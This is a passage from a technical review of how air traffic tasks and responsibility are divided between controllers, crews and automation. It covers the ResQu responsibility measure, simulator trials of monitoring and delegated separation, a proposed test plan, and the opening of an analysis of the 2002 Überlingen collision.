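
Because each aircraft has its own nodes, the search can split one kind of action between air and ground. It did so when minimising transfer, with the ground responsible for everything and direct work required to be equal. According to the thesis's results table, the crews of aircraft 1 and 2 calculate their own distance to the runway, while the ground calculates it for aircraft 3. The thesis's text reverses the two sides, but the table gives the complete allocation.

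The split arises because the search can use nodes of different weights to even out the totals. Aircraft 3 uses interval management throughout its approach, so its distance calculation runs more often and has a heavier node. In the same allocation, the ground performs all eight actions for aircraft 3, while the crews take over two of nine for aircraft 1 and four of eight for aircraft 2.

A controller working under this allocation would have to remember a different division of work for each aircraft, which the model does not account for. Real controllers might check an action that was not theirs to check, or assume that a crew was handling something it was not.

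Treating aircraft differently can still work if the division is simple. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, studied a concept in which either the controller or the automation handles a whole flight. This avoids what de Rooij calls "mixed authority over individual flights". The simulator trials used professional controllers from the Maastricht centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe. The controllers preferred to divide flights by how each flight interacted with other traffic, and most rejected a division by geographic sector. In a later trial, the interaction-based division was slightly more efficient than a simpler one based on traffic flows.

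These trials divided work between controllers and automation, not between controllers and crews, so they do not directly test Bhattacharyya's allocations. They do suggest a useful restriction on the search. A designer could require that all closely related actions for one aircraft stay on the same side, or that each kind of action go to the same side for every aircraft. Either rule would raise the minimum transfer or leave it unchanged, and any increase would be the extra transfer that the simpler arrangement requires.

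### The cost of keeping responsibility fixed

The search keeps responsibility fixed, which suits an operation where the law has already assigned it. In a new concept of operations, the rules may still be open, and a designer who relies on the search could miss a better allocation. In the three-action example, giving R to the air while responsibility stays on the ground leaves the controller with a load of 40 and requires 22 values to pass between the two sides. Moving responsibility for R to the crew as well removes the 20 checks, so each side has a load of 20 and only 2 values have to pass.

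It is safer to list the responsibility allocations that the rules permit, or that a regulator might accept, and run the search separately for each one than to let the search choose responsibility freely. A free search could minimise transfer by always making whoever performs an action responsible for it. Every mismatch would then disappear from the model, even if nobody had checked whether that person could reasonably answer for the outcome.

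## Measuring how much the responsible person affects the outcome

A check adds one action to a person's taskload whether or not it can change the outcome, so a captain who can overrule the flight management system may have the same taskload as one who cannot. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring the person's influence instead. The model gives a number from 0 to 1 for the person's share in determining what the person and the machine do together.

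Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility and distinguish it from legal responsibility. A rule can make someone legally responsible before a flight begins, whereas causal responsibility depends on how much that person contributes to the result. The responsibility column of an allocation table records legal or organisational responsibility. "Human share" is a less confusing name for what ResQu measures.

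### Entropy and the human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before we know it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because we can nearly always guess the result. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after we learn something relevant. If Z is the action finally carried out and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and selected, then:

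**Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise enters the combined system and no information is lost in it, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person. The share is 0 if Y completely determines the action and 1 if Y does not help predict it.

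They also assume that the probabilities stay constant, although learning and fatigue change them, and that a long enough record would reveal them. The model ignores time, so a correct decision that comes too late counts the same as a prompt one.

An analyst can predict the share without a record of people's decisions, but must make further assumptions. In their predictions, Douer and Meyer assume that the person is rational, knows how accurate the automation is and values the possible outcomes as the automation's designers do. They also assume that the person and the automation observe different, uncorrelated features of the situation.

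### An alert that a controller sometimes overrules

Suppose a display shows "conflict" for half of all pairs of aircraft and "no conflict" for the rest. A controller makes the final decision and departs from the display at random 10% of the time, equally often in both directions. The decisions then fall into four groups:

| Display | Controller decides "conflict" | Controller decides "no conflict" |
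|---|---|---|
| "Conflict" | 45% | 5% |
| "No conflict" | 5% | 45% |

The controller's decisions are also split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit. The controller departs from the display 10% of the time, so the uncertainty that remains for someone who can see the display is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore about 47%. If the controller departed from the display only 1% of the time, 0.08 bits would remain and the share would be about 8%.

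For alerts like this one, Douer and Meyer reduce their definition to (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X), where X is the person's decision and Y is the alert. The four groups in the table have a joint entropy of 1.47 bits. Subtracting 1 bit for the alert and dividing by 1 bit for the decision again gives 47%.

This controller has a share of 47% but changes only one decision in ten, at random, and the share does not measure whether the changes are improvements. A controller who ignored the display and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who always did the opposite of what the display recommended would have a share of zero, because the display would still predict every decision.

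The share also depends on how common alerts are. If the display shows "conflict" for only 1% of pairs and the controller goes against it 1% of the time, whichever message it shows, the share is 58% instead of 8%. Half of the controller's "conflict" decisions are then about pairs that the display had cleared. Analysts should therefore check how often each system gives an alert before comparing shares between systems.

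### Accurate automation and legal responsibility

Douer and Meyer demonstrated the model on a hypothetical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. A rational operator relies more on the automation as it becomes more accurate, so the human share falls. The share fell below 20% when the automation's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from other objects) was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero when the automation's sensitivity was more than three times the operator's.

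When the operator and the automation were equally sensitive, the operator's share was 60–80% if both were poor and 40–60% if both were good. Different priorities can also raise the operator's share. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rose from under 10% to 40–50% if their thresholds for calling something a target differed by more than a factor of ten. For example, an operator who dreads hitting a civilian has good reason to distrust an accurate system designed mainly to avoid missing targets.

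A person who rightly follows a very accurate system can have almost no measurable influence on the outcome and still be fully responsible in law. A crew that obeys every resolution advisory from TCAS has no share in choosing the manoeuvre, but the pilot in command remains responsible for the aircraft.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a similar case at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. A faulty sensor can report a full container as empty, and the detergent then ruins the milk, but "empty" readings are correct 99.975% of the time.

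The operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly from memory 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, an alert that it is empty is correct 99.775% of the time. The expected cost of washing it then is about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while the expected cost of going to check is about 748 shekels in delay. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's share is zero.

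The researchers then asked five people at the dairy how responsible an operator was for ruining 2,000 litres of milk by obeying a false alert. The control-room operator thought the person had little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker thought the person was fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal, but *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a similar pattern among people judging drivers who could not reasonably have avoided a crash.

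The managers may have had a better case than one would infer from the zero. In the scenario, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours. As the supervisor pointed out, a quick call to ask would probably have exposed the false alert. The calculation included only washing the container and walking over to inspect it, and it used the operators' average accuracy. It therefore gives the best response to a typical alert, without accounting for what someone could have learned about this one.

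A share near zero may also mean either that the person can overrule the automation but rarely has a reason to, or that the person is in Woods's double bind and has no workable way to overrule it. Both cases would leave the same record of decisions. ResQu measures the influence a person has had, not their power to intervene.

### Comparing the predictions with people's decisions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as quality inspectors and decided from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective. The heights of intact and defective items overlapped, so the students could not always judge correctly by height. An automated aid showed green for "intact" and red for "defective".

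The researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. Each student did 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 with each aid were mainly practice. In a second experiment, 30 more students did the harder version with two strong aids. One used the threshold that suited the students' own payoffs, while the other was set to miss almost no defects and flagged about 80% of items.

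| Student's own accuracy | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong, matching threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong, set to miss few defects | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that the model can predict behaviour. However, a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far from the measured values. When people with low accuracy used a strong aid with a matching threshold, the model underestimated their share by more than 30 percentage points in both experiments. This situation is also the most relevant to a person supervising very capable automation.

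The students' extra influence made the results worse. With the strong aid, the less accurate students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and always follow the aid. A designer who tried to maximise the human share could therefore end up with a less accurate system.

The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Their ratings closely followed the measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on their actual contribution.

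In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) repeated the harder version of the task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair made the decisions and the other watched. The measured share was 49% with the strong aid (12% predicted) and 81% with the weak one (69% predicted).

The students who made the decisions rated their responsibility at 2.5 with the strong aid and 4.5 with the weak one. The observers' ratings were 3.1 and 4.2, so they adjusted less for the difference between the aids. A manager or investigator might also adjust too little, although a study of students watching a rectangle task is only weak evidence of that.

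The original ResQu paper gives the correct formula for these calculations. The papers on the dairy and on both sets of experiments misprint it, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator. The misprint makes no difference in the first conflict example, where both terms are 1 bit, but with alerts for only 1% of pairs it would reduce the share from 58% to 15%.

### Judging a single decision

The formula does not account for what is at stake in each decision, so an average share can hide the most important decision. Suppose a controller departs from the conflict display once in 10,000 decisions and prevents a collision by doing so. If alerts still make up half of all messages, the controller's share is only about 0.15%.

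An investigator also cannot calculate an average from one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observations. The other compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best available choice.

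In their example, a system reports a dangerous event. The probability that the event is real is 72% based on the system alone and 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's estimate, so the person's share of the information is 79%. The person rejects the alert, but the event turns out to be real.

The decision was still correct on the evidence, because with the payoffs in the example, rejecting the alert had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it had an expected value of −8.4. The person therefore gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, even though they contributed most of the information behind a decision that ended badly. At the dairy, the operator had a share of zero, yet most of the respondents still assigned full blame, so blame can be higher or lower than causal influence would suggest.

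The reasonableness score depends on the units in which the analyst expresses the payoffs. The score is e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference in payoff between the best choice and the actual one. Accepting the alert would have been 16 points worse than rejecting it, which gives a score of almost zero. If the analyst divided every payoff by 100, the gap would be 0.16 and the same mistake would score 85%. Investigators could use the score to find the better choice, but they would need a fixed and justified scale to judge how bad a mistake was.

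### Recent alternatives

Newer work measures other kinds of influence. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) argue that formal measures of responsibility, including those based on information theory, require too much computation for people and vehicles moving through a shared space. Their measure compares the number of collision-free movements available to one agent with the number it would have had if another agent had moved as expected.

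For example, if a drone would normally leave a helicopter 100 equally sized sets of safe manoeuvres but cuts across its path and leaves 30, the drone's score is 0.7. A related score measures how much room an agent still has to manoeuvre safely after everyone else has moved. If it is zero, the others have left that agent no safe option. This score comes closer than ResQu to measuring the power to intervene, but George and colleagues illustrated it with simplified agents moving in two dimensions, and it counts physically possible manoeuvres whether or not a pilot would notice them in time.

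*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases responsibility on whether an agent could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. It divides responsibility among agents using the Shapley value, which is an agent's average contribution across every order in which the agents could join the group. In one example, an agent with an 80% chance of preventing the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 40% chance.

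Suppose a pilot has an 80% chance of preventing a collision and a controller, acting independently, has a 40% chance. Together they would prevent it 88% of the time. The pilot adds 80 percentage points if counted first and 48 if counted second, for an average of 64. The controller adds 40 or 8, for an average of 24. By this calculation, the pilot has about 73% of the responsibility, even if neither of them has ever had to intervene. Realistic values for the two chances are difficult to find.

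*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates two roles that ResQu can score identically. A human in the loop is part of the process, which cannot produce a decision without that person. A human on the loop is outside the process and can step in to correct it. Douer and Meyer found that both arrangements can give the same human share, because the person receives the same information and can make the same choices in each.

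If a controller has to approve each clearance that a computer proposes, the clearances stop when the controller is absent. If the computer issues them unless the controller objects, they continue. A controller who accepted every proposal would have a ResQu share of zero under both arrangements, even though only the first requires the controller's consent to each clearance.

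## Testing whether people can do the monitoring

The Schiphol simulation created a check for every mismatched action and assumed that the responsible person made it on time. Only experiments with pilots and controllers can show whether people manage this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave several reasons to expect that they would struggle. It dealt mainly with process plants, where an operator watched automatic systems, ready to take over if something went wrong.

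### What supervisors lose

An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Skills like this deteriorate without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may perform like a beginner after taking over. Operators also tend to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual.

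Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. A supervisor who suddenly has to act gets no such preparation.

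Bainbridge also cites research from 1950 onwards on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. It found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

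Designers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Even a fully alert operator cannot repeat the computer's reasoning as fast as it works, and so can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Woods later described much the same difficulty in users who could only accept or reject a machine's answer.

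Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and did not test it in a new experiment. Lapses in attention are easier to test for than loss of skill, because attention can lapse within an hour but skills may take months or years to fade. The trials described below lasted days and mostly used working controllers and pilots, who still had their manual skills. If Bainbridge is right, people who have never done the work by hand would perform worse than these participants did.

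### Controllers who only watch

In the 1990s, US planners proposed Free Flight, under which pilots would take over much of the work of keeping aircraft apart. In its most developed form, controllers would mainly monitor traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested how this change would affect controllers' ability to spot conflicts.

*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an online summary of the experiment, describes a simulator trial with 14 certified controllers, although another account gives 18. Each controller worked in four conditions, controlling the traffic or only monitoring it, with an average of 11 or 17 aircraft. Active controllers looked for conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them, while monitors only clicked a button when they detected a conflict. The researchers used the same traffic for both roles but rotated the sector boundaries and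 changed the routes and call signs, so that neither role had easier conflicts.

Active controllers reported conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance, compared with 197 seconds for monitors. Nearly all of this difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors reported conflicts about 118 seconds later than active controllers did. Monitoring caused no delay in moderate traffic.

Whether controllers performed the work or monitored it made no significant difference to how many conflicts they missed. The amount of traffic did make a significant difference, with 65% missed in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic. Neither role was a dependable check in heavy traffic, and the results don't support assuming that a controller who performs the work will catch what a monitor would miss.

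Controllers remembered little about individual aircraft, whether they were controlling or monitoring. They recalled 17% of altitudes correctly after controlling and 6% after monitoring, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their workload was no lower when they monitored, perhaps because watching took as much effort as they saved by not resolving conflicts. The workload result supports the simulations' treatment of monitoring as work.

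The controllers were new to traffic that did not follow fixed routes, and practice might have reduced the delay. They also monitored simulated pilots who kept their own aircraft separated, so the results may not apply exactly to controllers monitoring a computer. Still, the trial compared the two roles using the same people and equivalent traffic, and the delay appeared in the dense traffic that Free Flight was meant to accommodate.

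### Two NASA simulations with twice the traffic

In March 2010, NASA tested two ways of using automation to separate aircraft. *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*, by Wing, Prevot and colleagues, describes two experiments with the same airspace, aircraft and starting positions. Ten controllers took part at the Ames Research Center in California, and 48 airline pilots at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. Two of the pilots had not flown recently enough, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

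In the ground-based version, a computer looked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. It sent a new route directly to the aircraft if the change was small enough, for example no more than 2,200 feet of altitude or 60 degrees of heading. It referred larger changes to the controller. When a loss of separation was less than three minutes away, a second program calculated an emergency turn and sent it when two minutes remained.

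In the airborne version, each pilot had a similar tool in the cockpit. It detected conflicts and offered solutions, and the pilot had to choose one and fly it without delay. Controllers had no part in separating these aircraft. The pilots flew without a second crew member.

In both versions, the automation did all the conflict detection. Controllers and pilots were not responsible for finding conflicts, or liable for those the automation found too late. The experiments therefore tested whether people could step in after the automation referred a problem to them, but not how well people watch for conflicts.

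The main runs lasted 30 minutes, with traffic at 1.5 or 2 times a typical current maximum. Some runs also gave aircraft scheduled arrival times. To compare the two versions, the researchers looked at conflicts that involved the aircraft flown by the pilots and that fell within the four sectors staffed by the controllers. The table shows how long before the predicted loss of separation the automation first detected these conflicts, and how long before it they were finally cleared:

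| Traffic | Scheduled arrivals | Ground: detected | Ground: cleared | Airborne: detected | Airborne: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No | 8.5 min | 8.2 min | 7.0 min | 6.1 min |
| 1.5 times | Yes | 8.5 min | 8.1 min | 7.2 min | 6.3 min |
| 2 times | No | 7.7 min | 7.2 min | 6.8 min | 5.7 min |
| 2 times | Yes | 7.5 min | 6.3 min | 6.7 min | 5.7 min |

Both versions left more than five minutes to spare on average, but some conflicts became apparent much later, and these caused most of the trouble.

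The pilots' aircraft lost separation ten times, six of them inside the four sectors. The same aircraft had no losses there in the ground-based runs. Faults in the software that flew the background traffic contributed to nine of the ten losses, so this difference does not show that the ground-based version was safer. In some cases, the other aircraft broadcast the wrong target altitude, so the pilot's tool predicted no conflict. Wing and colleagues attribute five losses to faults alone, four to faults combined with pilot error, and one to an overloaded pilot who descended against the procedures.

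Because of these faults, a test of normal operations became an unplanned test of failures. In eight of the ten cases, the pilot had 20 seconds' warning or less. In five of those, the tool had no safe manoeuvre to offer or gave the pilot too little time and guidance to use one. Paying closer attention to the tool's warnings would not have helped, because they came too late. The pilots were responsible for separation but, for those few seconds, had little or no power to intervene. The losses cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the published analysis does not include a count of the times pilots coped with the same faults.

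The controllers had a different problem, which led to some losses among aircraft outside the comparison. Aircraft departing St Louis climbed steeply into dense traffic, and the computer often detected the conflicts with less than four minutes left. Controllers tried to stop the climb by radio, usually without time to check the new altitude for other conflicts. Meanwhile, the emergency program sometimes turned one or both aircraft. The controller could not stop it and then also had to deal with an aircraft that was off its route. Sometimes two or three of these conflicts arose at once.

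The researchers deliberately left out an override for the experiment and planned to add one later. Without it, the controllers were in something close to Woods's double bind, because they shared responsibility for separation with a program whose instructions they could not cancel.

Average workload again looked acceptable. After the 30-minute runs, controllers rated their mental demand at 3.0 out of 7, and 85% of the pilots' ratings were in the range the researchers had defined as acceptable. In shorter runs, all with twice the normal traffic, controllers gave the maximum rating of 7 18 times. All 18 ratings came from the two busier Kansas City sectors, so an average across the sectors would have hidden them.

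Controllers in the short runs also postponed work when they were busy. In some runs, arriving aircraft had a new delay of four to six minutes to absorb, and the controller had to arrange a longer route or a lower speed for each one. At the end of the 15 minutes, 41 to 48 of 120 aircraft were still more than two minutes early, compared with 5 when there were no new delays. Controllers had sensibly dealt with the nearest aircraft first, and only two of the remaining aircraft were within 25 minutes of the point where they had to be on time. Postponing work is not always a failure, so a test has to record whether the postponed action was still taken in time.

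Wing and colleagues found no substantial difference in performance or acceptability where they could compare the two versions. That fairly describes average results in normal conditions, but late conflicts matter more for assessing a mismatch. In both versions, some late conflicts left a person too little time to resolve them.

### Controllers who take the task back

Unlike the controllers at Ames, the controllers mentioned earlier were free to end a delegation, and they did so when pilots seemed to be waiting too long to resolve a conflict. Their trial, reported in *Air-Ground Integration Experiment* (DiMeo, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2002), finished in February 2000. It linked a Boeing 747 simulator in California to a control room in New Jersey, so that real crews and real controllers dealt with the same conflicts.

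The analysis covers 12 controllers from the Memphis centre and three two-pilot airline crews. Every participant worked under four sets of rules. One followed current practice, and another added a cockpit traffic display with conflict alerts. The other two gave crews increasing responsibility for separation. Each run contained 16 planned conflicts, in which two aircraft would collide if nobody acted. The controllers had a tool that predicted conflicts about 20 minutes ahead, and many already used it at work.

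Pilots liked the arrangement that gave them the most responsibility and rated both shared arrangements as safer than current practice. Controllers reported more workload and worried about safety. Both groups were judging the same flights, so asking only one group would have given a designer the wrong impression of how acceptable the concept was.

The controllers said they understood the traffic well under all four sets of rules, and the researchers found that safety had not suffered. A controller who cancels a delegation has therefore not necessarily lost track of the traffic. These controllers preferred to act earlier than the pilots did. A controller with several conflicts to handle may need to settle each one while there is still time for the next, whereas a pilot can wait to see how one encounter develops.

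The cancellations show that the controllers could intervene, but not that they needed to, because once a controller cancels, nobody can observe whether the crew would have solved the conflict. The trial changed the procedures as well as the responsibility, so it does not isolate the effect of making a person accountable.

Other trials had mixed results on workload. DiMeo and colleagues review a 1998 study by Hilburn, Bakker and Pekela in which controllers had less workload under Free Flight than under conventional control. In lighter traffic, workload fell further when controllers could see what pilots intended to do. Without that information, controllers made no more errors but reported more possible conflicts. But Corker, Fleming and Lane (2001) found high workload when most aircraft separated themselves, apparently because controllers had to communicate more. Controllers were also more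 likely to take direct control as the number of self-separating aircraft grew.

Monitoring may take little effort when controllers can see what will happen next, and much more when they have to ask. That would reconcile these results, but the two studies differed in other ways too, so the explanation is only plausible. Bhattacharyya reports a similar concern from trials near airports, where controllers worried about short-notice conflicts between self-separating aircraft and those they were controlling. Mixed traffic seemed workable only up to a limit, which fell as the airspace became more complex.

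### Delegating the spacing

The evidence is more favourable when controllers hand over a smaller task. In delegated spacing, the crew uses interval management to space their aircraft behind one that the controller names. The controller still manages the rest of the traffic and can end the arrangement.

In one set of simulations that Bhattacharyya reviews, arriving aircraft reached a fixed point at much more regular intervals when crews did the spacing. Measurements of where controllers looked suggested that they also needed to do less last-minute steering. Several studies of merging and spacing at cruising altitude found that controllers issued fewer instructions, talked less on the radio and had a lighter workload. Pilots and controllers generally welcomed the idea, and trials with other equipment found that pilots' workload remained tolerable.

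This is good evidence that delegating spacing can improve normal operations. It also shows that a mismatch does not have to overload the controller. If the controller remains responsible for minimum separation, the extra checking can take less work than giving the instructions it replaces.

Delegation also had drawbacks. In an early trial, limited delegation increased workload and communication for both pilots and controllers under certain conditions. Another study found that delegation changed the timing of controllers' radio calls as well as their number. A controller might make fewer calls but need to make several at once, when a delayed or lost message would do the most harm.

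Fewer instructions and steadier spacing also do not show that a controller would notice a failure. Regular gaps might make monitoring easier, because a faulty gap would stand out. But a controller who seldom sets speeds might become slower at correcting them, as Bainbridge would predict. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to make the spacing fail during a trial, for example by giving one crew's equipment the wrong aircraft to follow.

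### One supervisor, several aircraft

A remote supervisor may have to divide their attention among aircraft that fly themselves. Ryan's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports on a simulation by NASA and Wisk, a company developing an autonomous aircraft. The simulation was part of a five-year agreement on autonomous operations under instrument flight rules. NASA is considering remote supervision as a response to operating costs, the limited supply of pilots and growing demand for cargo flights. The two organisations plan to use the results in further work on communications, procedures and human oversight.

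The ratio of one person to three aircraft does not by itself confirm or contradict the older findings. If all three flights go smoothly, the supervisor may have little to do, and a low workload rating would not show whether they were still paying attention. Researchers would learn more from a fault on one aircraft while another needs help. They would have to measure how long the supervisor took to notice the fault and whether their handling of the second aircraft got worse in the meantime.

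De Rooij's results from Maastricht help designers divide flights between controllers and automation, but the efficiency they report does not measure how quickly controllers notice that the automation has mishandled a flight.

### A test plan

A useful trial starts from the time available. The analyst chooses a failure and works out how long the responsible person has to notice it:

**Time to notice = time until harm − time to decide − time to pass the instruction − time for the aircraft to respond**

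Suppose a wrong spacing speed becomes visible on the controller's display 240 seconds before two aircraft get too close. The controller needs 30 seconds to decide what to do and 20 seconds to reach the crew, and the aircraft needs 70 seconds to open the gap. That leaves the controller 120 seconds to notice the problem. These numbers are invented, and a real trial would measure each one.

The same comparison can be applied to Metzger and Parasuraman's results. In NASA's ground-based version, the emergency program took over three minutes before a conflict. A monitor who reported the conflict 197 seconds ahead would have 17 seconds to act before the takeover, while an active controller who reported it 251 seconds ahead would have 71. The two studies used different equipment and traffic, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a delay of less than a minute can use up most of the time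 a person has to act.

A trial should then record at least four things:

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Seconds from the first visible sign to the person's first response | An average that leaves out people who never noticed |
| Missed failures | Share of failures that nobody noticed in time | Failures so frequent that participants expect them |
| Successful interventions | Whether the action prevented harm without causing a new conflict | Counting every intervention as necessary |
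| Workload peaks | Actions and ratings in each minute of the run | A single rating at the end |

The average detection time can be especially misleading. Suppose ten controllers each face the spacing failure. Eight notice it within 80 seconds, with an average of 58, one takes 200 seconds, and one never notices. The nine who noticed average about 74 seconds, well under the 120-second limit, even though two of the ten failed to notice in time.

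DiMeo and colleagues measured workload with a keypad that prompted controllers for a rating every five minutes and recorded a missing answer after 20 seconds. Asking during the session is better than waiting until the end, although a one-minute peak in workload could still fall between two ratings. Researchers can fill the gaps with a log of each person's actions. They should also check when answers are missing, because a controller who ignores the keypad may be too busy to press it.

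Failures have to be rare, or participants will look for them. Bainbridge also warned that operators stop trusting a computer if designers deliberately make it fail more often. Ideally, each participant experiences one unexpected failure, and the researchers analyse any later ones separately. Some failures should come after more than half an hour of uneventful operation, when vigilance research predicts that monitoring is hardest. NASA's main runs ended at 30 minutes, so they could not test this.

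Testing whether people notice rare failures requires many participants. If each of n people faces one failure and all of them notice it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For 12 people, the number of controllers in DiMeo's analysis, this limit is 22%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 people with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. These figures assume that participants are independent and equally likely to miss the failure.

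How often failures go uncaught depends on the equipment's failure rate as well as the miss rate. If the spacing equipment fails once in 10,000 flights and controllers miss 20% of the failures, one flight in 50,000 has a failure that nobody catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a missed failure.

Researchers can judge the interventions by replaying the same traffic without them. If a controller cancelled a delegation and the replay shows that the crew's equipment would have kept the aircraft apart, the cancellation was cautious but unnecessary. A replay cannot fully reproduce what a human crew would have done, so in some runs researchers should also instruct the controller to let the crew continue, which is safe in a simulator. The crews should be real participants, as in DiMeo's trial, because the trial also has to measure delays in conversation.

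Most of these comparisons need a group that does the work instead of monitoring it, with the same traffic and failures. Another group could do the same monitoring without being told they are responsible for the outcome. This would separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of watching, although participants in a simulator have no reason to fear losing their licences. Researchers could test for loss of skill by bringing the monitors back after several months of little manual work.

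Comparing the groups also helps to explain a bad result. If active controllers catch the failure in time and monitors do not, the allocation has made the monitors less ready to respond. If both groups are too late, the failure leaves too little time for anyone, and assigning a more attentive monitor will not help.

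## Learning from collisions and crashes

Accident reports describe failures that happened, including ones that researchers did not think to test in simulator trials. The accounts are often second by second, with the crews' conversations and the controllers' radio calls. Investigators seldom write in terms of function allocation, so an analyst has to work out who was responsible for each action and whether that party could have changed the outcome.

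### How to read an accident report

The analyst works backwards from the impact and lists the critical actions, meaning those that would probably have prevented the accident if someone had done them differently or sooner. Each one raises the same questions:

1. Who carried out the action?
2. Who answered for its outcome under the rules in force that day?
3. What did that party know at the time?
4. How long did it have to intervene, after allowing for its other duties?
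5. Did the rules permit it to intervene, and did it have a control or radio channel that worked?

Hindsight distorts the third answer most. A reader can follow events in both cockpits and the control room at once, which nobody involved could do at the time, so writing a separate timeline for each party helps.

The answers distinguish three faults. A party has responsibility without authority when nobody has given it the job of stopping or changing the work, or when a rule forbids it to do so. A party with responsibility but no information is allowed to intervene, but does not know that it needs to or what would help. A party with responsibility but no time knows what to do only once it is too late.

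Analysts can easily mistake missing information for missing time, because a person who learns of a danger late also has little time left. They can distinguish the two by asking whether the person would have coped if warned as soon as any person or device could have detected the danger. If so, the person lacked information, but if even that warning would have left too few seconds, the problem was a lack of time.

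### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. A single controller in Zurich was handling both flights. The sequence below comes from the final report of Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

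| Time (UTC) | Before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev crew first calls Zurich, at 36,000 feet. The Boeing reached the same level 21 seconds earlier. |
| 21:33:24 | 2 min 8 s | A computer in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring control centre, warns of the conflict. Controllers there start telephoning Zurich but cannot get through. |
| 21:33:49 | 1 min 43 s | Last moment at which a normal descent by the Tupolev would preserve the required separation. |
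| 21:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 s | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 s | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear. |
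| 21:35:24 | 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Chris Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. His reconstruction shows that each party lacked information another had.

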